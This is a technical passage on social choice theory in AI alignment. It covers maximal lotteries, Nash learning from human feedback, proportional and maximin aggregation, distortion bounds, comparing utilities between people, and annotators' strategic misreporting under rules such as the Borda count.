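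Brandl and Brandt assume that there are at least five responses and that people may rank them in any way. They also assume that the set of allowed preferences treats all responses alike, includes complete indifference, and contains the reverse of every preference in it. They prove that a rule can then satisfy Pareto, IIA and anonymity (treating everyone equally) only if each person prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when, in that person's ranking, a response drawn from p is more likely to rank above one drawn from q than below it.

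On this domain, exactly one rule satisfies the three conditions. It puts p above q if

Σₐ Σ_b p(a) q(b) M(a, b) > 0.

The rule ranks lottery p above lottery q if, when we draw a response from each and pick a person at random, that person is more likely to prefer the draw from p than the draw from q. The best lottery under this rule is the maximal lottery. If the rule doesn't have to be anonymous, it may give people different weights, but every weight must be positive.

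This approach drops Arrow's requirement of a transitive social ranking. It compares single responses by majority vote, so the annotators' majority preferences still form a cycle, but adding lotteries provides an alternative that none of the three responses beats.

People's own preferences over lotteries can be cyclic too. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses a, b, c, d and compares these lotteries:

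| Lottery | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| q | 40% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| r | 0 | 60% | 0 | 40% |

A draw from p beats one from q 60 per cent of the time. A draw from q beats one from r 40 per cent of the time, loses 36 per cent of the time, and ties otherwise. A draw from r beats one from p 60 per cent of the time. She therefore prefers p to q, q to r, and r to p, although her ranking of the four responses is transitive.

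The theorem also uses a weaker form of IIA than the one Le Breton and Weymark apply to lotteries. It requires only that if everyone's preferences over all lotteries on some set of responses stay the same, so do the collective preferences over those lotteries. The stronger form applies to each pair of lotteries in isolation, and the rule violates it because the rule counts how often a draw from one lottery beats a draw from the other. With the stronger form, the theorem would become an impossibility result. Brandl and Brandt's other conditions are stronger than Arrow's, since anonymity implies non-dictatorship and their Pareto condition also applies when some people are indifferent.

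Without a transitive ranking, the developer has no list of second-best options to fall back on. If a safety filter blocks response z in the example with 23 voters, x beats y and gets a probability of one, although y had been more than twice as likely as x. The probabilities are therefore not a ranking, and the developer has to compute a new lottery whenever the available responses change. Brandl and Brandt reply that the rule can still compare any two lotteries and find a best one in every suitable set, which is enough for making choices.

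### Why expected utility brings the impossibility back

The required way of comparing lotteries leaves out how much better or worse one response is than another. Suppose an annotator's best response is slightly better than her second, while her third tells the user to take a dangerous dose. She must prefer a lottery with a 51 per cent chance of the best response and a 49 per cent chance of the dangerous one to getting the second for certain. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people's choices between gambles fit this method. I doubt many people would accept it for medical advice.

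Under expected utility theory, the annotator can give the dangerous response a very low utility and reject the gamble. But expected-utility preferences form a saturating domain, as described earlier, so Arrow's impossibility applies again. The weaker form of IIA doesn't help. In 1977, Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler used that same form and still proved an impossibility for at least four alternatives when individual and collective preferences both follow expected utility. Brandl and Brandt's theorem implies that no anonymous rule works, even if the collective preferences may be cyclic.

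Adding up utilities violates IIA if each person's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose Ana gives x, y and z utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and Ben gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. The total is 4/3 for x and 1 for y, so x comes first. If Ana raises her utility for y to 1/2, y comes first with 3/2, even though neither person has changed their preference between x and y, or between any lotteries over just those two. Brandl and Brandt's rule avoids this because a person's preference for x over y always counts the same.

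An exception arises when people sort responses into only two classes, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their expected-utility preferences then agree with the required way of comparing lotteries. Counting approvals satisfies all the conditions and produces a transitive collective ranking.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Finding a maximal lottery by linear programming requires a list of responses, and a language model can produce far too many to list. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead train the model to play the game. They start with a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. A language model can supply the initial judgements, which are then improved using human comparisons. Because the preference model doesn't score responses individually,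 it can represent cyclic preferences.

The goal is a policy π that does as well as possible against its most successful opponent:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′),

where P is the probability that a person prefers a response sampled from π to one sampled from π′. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Training repeats four steps:

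1. Sample one response to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Sample another from an opponent policy.
3. Ask the preference model how likely a person is to prefer the first response.
4. Use that probability as the reward, and adjust the current policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving far from the initial model.

A response's reward depends on the current opponent, so the response has no permanent score. Training therefore does not need a ranking of poor responses.

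The choice of opponent matters when preferences are cyclic. A policy that always gives x would learn to switch to z, then to y, and then back to x. In many algorithms for such games, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing many copies of a large model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, whose opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, provided the policy can set the probability of each response separately. A variant, Nash-EMA, uses a moving average of past policies' parameters as the opponent. Munos and colleagues tested versions of both on text summarisation, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge.

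The preference model also reduces a problem with standard reward models, whose ranking can change when the developer compares some pairs more often than others. In the preference model, extra comparisons of x with y make the estimate for that pair more precise but shouldn't bias it. A neural network trained on few examples of some kinds of pair may still estimate those preferences inaccurately.

Munos and colleagues illustrate how the Nash policy differs from RLHF with three types of people. The first type prefers y to x, the second x to z, and the third z to y, and each type is evenly split on the other two pairs. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population, the Nash policy gives x and y 35 per cent each and z 30 per cent, while RLHF without a penalty always gives x. If the shares change to 36, 32 and 32 per cent, the Nash policy gives x and y 32 per cent each and z 36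 per cent, but RLHF now always gives y.

### The link between the two, and a test with colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the maximal lottery is the target of Nash learning without the penalty. When nobody is indifferent, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b is one half plus half of a's margin over b as a share of the population, so using these probabilities as payoffs instead of margins doesn't change the best strategies. People who are indifferent must count as half a vote for each response, which happens automatically if they pick at random. The developer should also randomise the order in which annotators see the responses, in case they tend to choose the first.

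Nash learning therefore has the properties of maximal lotteries. It chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one, and adding a copy of one response doesn't change the probabilities of the others. If the developer adds an exact copy of z to the medicine cycle, z and its copy share z's one-third probability, and x and y keep one third each. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds *population consistency*, which requires that if two groups' preferences separately produce the same lottery, their combined preferences also produce it.

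The penalty weakens these guarantees. If the initial model rarely produces the Condorcet winner, the penalised policy won't give it a probability of one. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) warns that such penalties may change which conditions hold, though it cites a proof that IIA and population consistency still hold under one common form of penalty.

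*Jackpot!* asked a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, for its favourite colour. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons from an invented population. One copy of the model received standard RLHF, and another received self-play preference optimisation, a relative of Nash learning that rewards a response according to how many people prefer it to other samples from the same model.

| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
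|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same people without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| A cycle over the three colours | Always green | About a third each |

These results match the theory, but the task was much easier than writing open-ended text. Self-play used the exact percentages in the dataset instead of a learned preference model, and a tenth of each training batch consisted of colours drawn uniformly so that the model would try them all.

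The first two rows are also meant to show that self-play satisfies IIA. However, blue is a Condorcet winner in both, and IIA in Brandl and Brandt's sense applies to the collective comparison of two responses, not to their probabilities. The probabilities violate IIA in the same example in which the Copeland rule does. When the second annotator in the medicine cycle moves x above z, x's probability rises from one third to one and y's falls to zero.

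A Condorcet winner may rarely exist among all the texts a model could write. *Jackpot!* therefore suggests aiming for the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it by majority vote. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the Smith set might be a collection of good summaries. But if majority preferences form cycles that link good responses to poor ones, the set may contain poor responses too.

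### When 51 per cent get everything

Nash probabilities change gradually as preferences shift within a cycle, but not when there are only two responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, note that if 51 per cent of people prefer x to y, both RLHF and Nash learning always give x. If two people in a hundred switch from x to y, both methods always give y. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) responds to this sensitivity by looking for the lottery with the best worst-case result across several plausible mixes of the population.

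Letting users choose among several samples doesn't help the minority either, since every sample is x. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that drawing more responses from a Nash policy does not, in general, achieve the paper's goal of serving all users.

Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. This share can't be determined from pairwise comparisons. If half the population ranks x, y, z and the other half z, y, x, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half ranks y, x, z and the other half z, x, y, but then y has half the first places and x has none. The comparisons do limit how large the share can be. Everyone who ranks x first prefers x to every other response, so x's share can't exceed the lowest percentage x gets in any comparison. The proposed rule makes each response's probability proportional to this upper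 limit.

The two panels of a hundred people from earlier show how it works. In panel A, majority voting gives a clear order, while panel B contains a cycle:

| Panel and response | Ranked first | Upper limit | Proportional rule | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | 92% | 94% | 88.7% | 100% |
| A: y | 4% | 6% | 5.7% | 0% |
| A: z | 4% | 6% | 5.7% | 0% |
| B: x | 35% | 40% | 34.8% | 42.9% |
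| B: y | 35% | 40% | 34.8% | 28.6% |
| B: z | 30% | 35% | 30.4% | 28.6% |

The rule satisfies four conditions. First, moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. Maximal lotteries violate this condition, as the example with 23 voters showed. Second, the rule satisfies a Pareto condition: if everyone ranks one response below another, the lower one gets zero probability. Third, under *population-proportional alignment*, each response's probability is at least a positive fraction α of its share of first places, where α may depend on the population. Fourth, a group with the same first choice can gain only a limited amount by misreporting its other preferences. For example, a group that makes up 20 per cent of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above 60 per cent.

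The guarantee of proportionality can be weak. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. They also prove that no rule can be proportional in this sense and always choose a Condorcet winner, since a response preferred by 51 per cent would then always be chosen, leaving the other 49 per cent with nothing. They therefore add a setting, β, that shifts probability towards the responses with the highest limits. The rule is as proportional as possible when β is zero, and always chooses a Condorcet winner, if there is one, when β is very high.

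They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using simulated preferences about colours and AI judgements about the expertise and style of answers. The comparison method for the language model was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rate is the chance that a person or simulated judge prefers the method's output to a random film or to the original model's answer:

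| Test | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional (β = 0) | 59.9% | 0.487 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Colours | Proportional (β = 0) | 61.6% | 0.088 |
| Colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.000 |
| Expertise | Proportional (β = 0) | 76.1% | 0.143 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.132 |
| Style | Proportional (β = 0) | 84.0% | 0.501 |
| Style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.379 |

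Proportionality lowered popularity a great deal for films and colours and very little for expertise and style. But an α of 0.088 means one colour got less than a tenth of its proportional share. The improvement on expertise was tiny, and Kim and colleagues say using GPT-4.1 to classify the answers added noise.

The rule can also make an output more likely to be chosen when copies of it are added. Suppose the developer adds a copy of z to panel B and people split evenly between the two versions. Each version has a limit of 35 per cent, so their combined probability rises from 30.4 to 46.7 per cent, whereas a maximal lottery would keep the total at 28.6 per cent. A language model that paraphrases one answer many times could therefore make that answer much more likely.

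Whether proportionality is desirable depends on what people disagree about. If 51 per cent prefer formal answers and 49 per cent informal ones, always being formal seems unfair. But if 5 per cent prefer a dangerous answer to a safe one, the proportional rule gives the dangerous answer to one user in twenty, while the maximal lottery never does.

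## Strength of preference and comparisons between people

A rule that uses only rankings gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. Suppose we could measure how much each of three annotators would benefit from each response to the medicine question:

| Annotator | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Lowest | 0 | 5 | 4 |

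A majority prefers x to both other responses. The *utilitarian* rule, which adds up the utilities, puts z first. The *maximin* rule, which ranks responses by the utility of whoever is worst off, puts y first. Both rules produce a transitive ranking, satisfy Weak Pareto and have no dictator. They also satisfy a version of IIA in which the ranking of two responses may depend only on everyone's utilities for those two. Using utilities can therefore avoid Arrow's impossibility, but only if they can be compared between people.

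### What each rule needs to know

In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced Arrow's social welfare function with a *social welfare functional*, which turns a list of utility functions, one per person, into a social ranking. Different numbers can describe the same facts, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and a rule shouldn't change its ranking when only the description changes. The less the numbers mean, the more changes the ranking must survive:

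| What the utilities mean | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | A different increasing function for each person | Dictatorship |
| Relative gaps within one person (cardinal) | u becomes aᵢ + bᵢu, with a separate aᵢ and positive bᵢ for each person | Dictatorship |
| Gaps comparable between people | u becomes aᵢ + bu, with one positive b for everyone | Weighted sums, including the utilitarian rule |
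| Levels comparable between people | The same increasing function for everyone | Maximin and other rules that follow one position, such as the second worst off |
| Gaps and levels both comparable | u becomes a + bu, with the same a and positive b for everyone | All of these, and mixtures such as the average plus the minimum |

The annotators' table shows why the utilitarian rule needs comparable gaps. If we divide annotator 3's utilities by ten, that annotator's ranking and relative gaps stay the same, but the totals become 12 for x, 10.5 for y and 9 for z, so x now comes first. Maximin needs comparable levels, because subtracting 5 from annotator 3's utilities does not change the order of the totals but changes the lowest utilities to −5 for x, 0 for y and 4 for z, so maximin now picks z instead of y.

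Ranking outputs by the product of everyone's utilities requires no comparisons between people if each person's utility has a natural zero and is always above it. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the order stays the same.

### Why cardinal utility alone does not help

When preference scales have no natural zero, knowing the relative sizes of the gaps between each person's options is no better than knowing how each person ranks them. Sen proved this in 1970, and Bordes and colleagues give a version of the argument.

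If utilities can't be compared between people, the social ranking must stay the same when we multiply each person's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, even if we use different numbers for different people. Suppose Ana's utilities for x and y are 1 and 0.9 in one profile, and 1 and 0 in another. Multiplying the first pair by 10 and subtracting 9 gives the second. We can find numbers that do the same for anyone who orders x and y the same way in both profiles. If everyone does, we can rescale the first profile to match the second on x and y without changing the social ranking. By IIA, the social ranking of x and y is then the same in both profiles. It therefore depends only on how each person orders x and y, so Arrow's theorem applies.

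We could measure Ana's utility gap between x and y against her gap between y and a third output, z. IIA rules out using that comparison to rank x and y, which is why scaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 violated IIA in the earlier example with Ana and Ben.

### The same rules on restricted domains

Economists first worked out which aggregation rules each kind of information about utilities allows by assuming that people could have any utilities. Bordes and colleagues show that no other rules become possible on suitably saturating domains, so realistic limits on preferences don't give a developer more options if they leave such a domain.

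Their proof replaces free triples with *utility-free* triples, to whose three members people may assign any combination of utilities. Two older theorems then apply to each triple. In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that a rule must work from the utilities alone if it satisfies IIA and treats two alternatives as equal whenever everyone is indifferent between them. If such a rule ranks an output with utilities (6, 6, 0) below one with (5, 5, 5), it must do so whichever outputs have those utilities. In 1980 Kevin Roberts proved a related result from Weak Pareto and a continuity condition. He showed that there is a continuous function of people's utilities such that whenever one output has a higher value than another, the social ranking places it higher.

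The triples connect as in the earlier proofs. If the rule ranked the same two lists of utilities differently on two triples that share a pair, it would have to give that pair two conflicting rankings.

When everyone has the same set of admissible utility functions, Weak Pareto and indifference settle the trivial pairs. Otherwise, Roberts's result requires a third alternative whose utilities can lie at any chosen point between those of the pair. Bordes and colleagues give versions of the result for selfish preferences and for alternatives with both shared and personal parts, such as one underlying model with individual settings.

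This framework also covers linear rewards over an embedding. If annotators may have any weights and any additive constant, the free triples found earlier are also utility free, and the same chains connect all the pairs. So a developer who assumes linear rewards needs comparisons between people just as much as one who allows any preferences.

### What a learned reward supplies

A reward model's scores have no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry fit uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of its predictions.

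The unit is no more natural. Suppose a person with utility u chooses x over y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The number β is the person's *precision*, meaning how closely their choices follow their utilities. Only the product of β and the utility gap can be estimated from choices, so someone with twice the gap and half the precision makes the same choices with the same frequency. For a group, the fitted gap also depends on how much the members disagree. If 73 per cent of members always choose x and 27 per cent always choose y, the fitted utility of x is one point higher than that of y, however much they all care.

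Fitting a separate reward model for each group therefore gives at best cardinal utility without comparisons between groups. To add the rewards up, the developer must assume that every group has the same precision. The following example has two groups of equal size:

| Group | Choices | Fitted lead | Utility lead if β is 1 for both | Utility lead if β is 1 for users and 4 for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
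| Users | 73% choose x | 1 for x | 1 for x | 1 for x |
| Doctors | 88% choose y | 2 for y | 2 for y | 0.5 for y |
| Sum | | y ahead by 1 | y ahead by 1 | x ahead by 0.5 |

The doctors may have much more at stake, or they may just be more consistent because they have practice judging medical advice. The comparisons are the same in both cases, but dividing the doctors' reward by four reverses the choice.

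In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if social preferences follow expected utility and respect unanimous indifference, they must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the units for measuring each person's utility. Dividing the doctors' reward by four has the same effect as dividing their weight by four, so a developer can't settle the weights without also settling the units.

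*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* fits a separate linear reward for each participant in four datasets. Participants' preferences differed in direction on trolley problems and chatbot responses, but mostly in magnitude on kidney allocation and food distribution. However, the model treats everyone's answers as equally precise, so a large magnitude may mean either strong feelings or careful answers.

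### How much average utility pooled comparisons lose

Even if utilities are comparable and everyone has the same precision, pooled comparisons may fail to identify the output with the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this failure by a method's *distortion*. Distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

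Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the precision is 5, and there is a long list of outputs that includes one called a. About 20 per cent of users value a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 per cent value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The average utility is about 0.20 for a and 0.08 for each of the others. Yet every comparison between two outputs splits evenly across the population, so someone who sees only one comparison per user cannot tell which output is a.

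This loss occurs because the curve σ flattens out. A gap of 1 moves a user's choice 49 percentage points away from an even split. A gap of 0.1 moves it 12 points, a quarter as far, although the preference is only a tenth as strong. The many mild preferences therefore cancel out the few strong ones.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

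D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. The proof starts from an inequality for a user whose utilities for two outputs are u and v:

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(Lu − ℓv), where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

A response from the Nash policy beats one from the best possible policy at least half the time. Averaging the inequality over users and responses then shows that L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best possible average. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals D. The proof for the Borda count uses the inequality twice, so its upper bound is D²:

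| Precision β | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For high precision, Borda's distortion is at least about β, or twice that of Nash learning. When the developer also keeps the policy close to the initial model, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it is unbounded whatever the value of β. Scores that fit the most common comparisons can be badly wrong about rarely compared outputs, and the constraint may restrict the developer to those outputs. The bound for Nash learning holds in all these cases.

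Careful annotators make the guarantee worse. People make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes carry information about how strong their preferences are. Annotators who never made mistakes would reveal only their rankings.

The analysis assumes that utilities can be compared between people, because average utility has no meaning unless everyone's utilities are on the same scale from 0 to 1. It also depends on where zero is set on that scale. If the outputs in the example were worth 0.60 and 0.48 on average, the gap would still be 0.12, but the ratio would fall from about 2.5 to 1.25.

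### Protecting the group that does worst

A good average can hide poor outcomes for one group. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2024, in work cited by Gölz and colleagues, that RLHF may follow a majority and ignore a minority. Chakraborty's group proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts annotators into hidden preference types, learns a reward for each, and trains the policy to raise the lowest of those rewards.

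This is the maximin rule with groups in place of people, so it needs comparable levels, which the fit does not supply. Take the users and doctors again, with the fitted leads of 1 for x and 2 for y. The developer must decide which output counts as zero for each group:

| Convention | Users: x, y | Doctors: x, y | Lowest for x | Lowest for y | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of x and y is zero | 0.5, −0.5 | −1, 1 | −1 | −0.5 | y |
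| A refusal is zero | 1.5, 0.5 | 4, 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | x |

The second row assumes that users find a refusal only slightly worse than either answer, while doctors find it much worse. The two conventions fit the data equally well.

*Algorithmic Impact* sets the zero point at a model that chooses at random between two responses. Some of the 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset end up below that level under both the utilitarian rule and RLHF. The developer can instead maximise the weighted total while keeping everyone above a chosen floor, and setting the highest floor that everyone can reach gives the maximin solution. This still maximises a weighted sum, but with extra weight on annotators who would otherwise fall below the floor. Raising the floor lowers the average, and a small number of annotators account for most of that reduction.

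An annotator who clicks at random has a fitted reward close to zero for every response, so their measured gain from any policy is also close to zero. Maximin would then give priority to raising that annotator's reward, even though it is low because of carelessness rather than need.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid ranking groups against each other. Their system knows which groups each user belongs to and can use a different lottery for each combination. Groups may overlap, so the developer can't simply train one policy for each. In the limit of unlimited data, they guarantee a distortion of at most D for all groups simultaneously. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single lottery for that group. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but rises sharply if one group is very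 small. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the policy is allowed to give that response every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Doubling all of one group's utilities doesn't change its distortion, so this measure doesn't require comparing utilities between groups. It still requires comparing them between members of the same group, and the theorem assumes the same precision for everyone. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Using ratings to measure welfare assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

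### Asking people for their utilities

A developer could ask for utilities directly. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, propose this for an AI system that makes social decisions, such as setting tax rates. A panel of assessors reports utilities for predicted states of society, on a scale with a fixed minimum and maximum. The system combines them with a power mean,

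W = ((u₁^q + … + uₙ^q)/n)^(1/q),

where q = 1 gives the average. As q falls towards minus infinity, W approaches the lowest utility, which gives maximin. At q = 0, the formula's limit is the geometric mean, which ranks states by the product of utilities.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a policy aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise expected welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less. A policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, with a chosen probability, it comes within a chosen distance ε of the best achievable welfare. They prove that such a policy exists for any finite q if the system's predictions are accurate enough. For every state and action, the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities must be below

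ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8R²),

where γ is the discount factor and R is the range of possible welfare over time. Suppose utilities span one point, each period counts for 90 per cent of the one before, and ε is a tenth of R. The limit is then 0.000000125. To meet it for an event with a true probability of 50 per cent, the system would have to predict between about 49.975 and 50.025 per cent. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that the condition is hard to satisfy. As an alternative, they propose blocking any action that might lead to a state from which even the best policy would be unsatisfactory.

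The informational assumptions are just as demanding. The population, its utilities and their meanings must all stay constant over time. Berdoz and Wattenhofer also stress that a common reporting scale doesn't make the reports comparable. Yet they require IIA, Weak Pareto and equal treatment of everyone, which Sen showed are incompatible if utilities convey only the relative sizes of gaps within each person's preferences. The power mean therefore needs utilities to carry more information. The average needs gaps to be comparable between people, and the minimum needs levels to be comparable. The geometric mean needs only a natural zero for each person, while other values of q need both a natural zero and a common unit. The existence theorem doesn't cover maximin because it requires q to be finite.

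### Benchmarks in place of utilities

A rule can also use more information about people's rankings without using utilities. In *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2003) examine how much more it needs when two or more goods are divided among people with selfish preferences, as in the earlier case of computing time and expert checks. They let the ranking of two divisions depend on each person's *indifference surfaces*, each of which contains all the bundles that the person finds exactly as good as a given one.

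| What the rule may use, besides preferences between the two divisions | What is possible with Weak Pareto |
|---|---|
| How much of one good each person would trade for a little more of another | Only dictatorship |
| The part of each surface that lies within the total goods needed for the two divisions | Only dictatorship |
| The part of each surface within a fixed distance of the person's bundle | Rules without a dictator, but none that treats everyone equally |
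| The point where each surface meets a fixed line of benchmark bundles | Rules that treat everyone equally |

Information near the two bundles therefore isn't enough for a fair rule, however broadly we define "near". The non-dictatorial rule in the third row has little appeal. Under it, Ana decides unless both of her bundles are so small that their surfaces lie entirely within a small region around zero, in which case Ben decides.

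The rule for the last row follows an idea of Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler. The developer chooses a benchmark bundle and finds the multiple of it that each person considers as good as their own share. Divisions then rank by the smallest of these multiples. Suppose Ana values an hour of computing time and an expert check equally, while Ben values a check three times as much as an hour. The developer compares two divisions of eight hours and four checks:

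| Division | Ana's share | Ben's share | Multiples of (1 hour, 1 check) | Multiples of (10 hours, 1 check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 hours, 2 checks | 2 hours, 2 checks | Ana 4, Ben 2 | Ana 0.73, Ben 0.62 |
| y | 5 hours, 1 check | 3 hours, 3 checks | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 0.55, Ben 0.92 |

With the first benchmark, y ranks higher because its smallest multiple is 3, against 2 for x. With the second, x ranks higher by 0.62 to 0.55. The rule uses no information about who feels better off, but the choice of benchmark affects the ranking as a comparison between people would. Unlike the Borda count, the rule ranks x and y the same way whichever other candidates the developer samples, as long as the benchmark stays fixed.

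Existing preference datasets don't contain the necessary information. The developer would have to offer each person a choice between their share and various multiples of the benchmark until it found the multiple they valued as much as their share. If people answered without error, seven questions would narrow the range of possible multiples to 1/128 of its original width. Real answers are noisy, so the developer would have to repeat questions and look for the multiple that the person chooses half the time. Pooling one comparison from each user can't replace this, because each person has their own multiple.

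Fleurbaey and colleagues leave shared goods to later research, but the same rule works for a shared chatbot response if there is a series of benchmarks that everyone ranks in the same order. For example, the benchmarks could be an excellent answer delivered after different delays. Each user would name the delay that makes the excellent answer exactly as good as the response they have now, and responses would rank by the longest delay any user names, with shorter delays ranking higher. If an impatient user considers a mediocre answer now as good as an excellent one in two minutes, and a patient user names an hour, the rule would treat the patient user as worse off.

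## Strategic reporting

An annotator who knows how a developer combines labels may get a better result by giving false ones. Suppose three annotators compare every pair of four responses to the medicine question: the direct answer x, the long answer y, the referral z and the harmful response h. The developer then uses the response with the most wins, which is the Borda winner. Ben and Cleo rank the responses x, y, z, h, while Ana ranks them y, x, z, h:

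| Ranking Ana reports | Wins for x | Wins for y | Wins for z | Wins for h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y, x, z, h (honest) | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| y, z, h, x (false) | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Ana gets her favourite by changing two of her six labels. One of the changed labels now marks doubling the dose as better than the direct answer. If Ben and Cleo respond by placing y last in the same way, x and z tie for first with six wins each, although all three annotators prefer both x and y to z.

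The trick works because the Borda count violates IIA, so Ana's labels for z and h affect how x compares with y. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard reward models can follow the Borda count, and noted that this gives annotators a reason to misreport.

### Rules that choose one output

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get an output they prefer by reporting a false ranking, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two outputs is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the output the voter likes less.

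Suppose people may submit any ranking, the rule always chooses exactly one output, and at least three outputs can win. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that a strategyproof rule must then have a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners is always chosen. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes neither IIA nor Weak Pareto. It covers the Borda count, instant runoff, ranked pairs, and the Copeland and Kemeny rules, once the developer has settled how to break ties. Each of these rules rewards a false report in some profile, though the theorem doesn't establish how often.

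### The link to Arrow's conditions

Restricting preferences might help here, as it sometimes does with Arrow's theorem. Kalai and Muller proved in 1977 that it helps in exactly the same cases. A common domain allows a non-dictatorial strategyproof voting rule if and only if it allows a non-dictatorial social welfare function that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto. A domain that is too rich for Arrow's conditions is therefore too rich for strategyproof choice as well, provided that:

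- everyone has the same admissible rankings, these contain no ties, and any combination of them can occur;
- the voting rule accepts only admissible rankings as ballots;
- the rule can choose a winner from every menu of outputs, and never chooses one that everyone ranks below another on the menu;
- if the winner from one menu is also on a smaller menu, it wins there too.

We turn a voting rule of this kind into a social ranking by putting x above y if x wins from the menu {x, y}. The ranking is transitive because the winner from any three outputs must also beat each of the other two. IIA follows from strategyproofness. Suppose Ana changes her ballot but still prefers, say, x to y, and the winner from {x, y} changes. Then one of her two ballots makes x win and the other makes y win. If her true ranking is the one that makes y win, she gains by submitting the other, which contradicts strategyproofness.

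In the opposite direction, suppose a social welfare function for Ana and Ben meets Arrow's conditions, and the highest-ranked output on each menu wins. Then Ana cannot change the winner from x to y, which she prefers, by misreporting. When she is honest, x ranks above y, so by Weak Pareto Ben must prefer x. By IIA, a false ballot from Ana can change the social ranking of x and y only if it puts x above y. But then both ballots put x above y, so by Weak Pareto x still ranks above y.

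For larger groups, the proof uses a rule under which only Ana and Ben decide, so a domain that passes the test may still allow only unattractive rules. *Essential aggregation procedures on restricted domains of preferences* (Blair and Muller, 1983) characterises the domains on which every voter can have some power. It also allows the admissible rankings to differ between voters.

The equivalence applies to the linear rewards discussed earlier. Whenever Arrow's conditions imply a dictator over a finite list of outputs, strategyproofness also implies one under the conditions listed above.

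### When the conditions fail

Requiring a rule to cover every menu of responses, rather than only the full list, can make a dictator unavoidable. Suppose there are four responses, x, y, z and w, and every annotator ranks either x or y first but may order the other three in any way. Annotators can then hold any strict order over {x, z, w} and any strict order over {y, z, w}. Because these sets share a pair, Arrow's conditions make one annotator the dictator over both sets and, by transitivity, over x and y too. But a developer who only ever chooses from the full list can hold a majority vote between x and y among an odd number of annotators. That rule is strategyproof, treats all annotators equally, and never chooses a response that everyone ranks below another.

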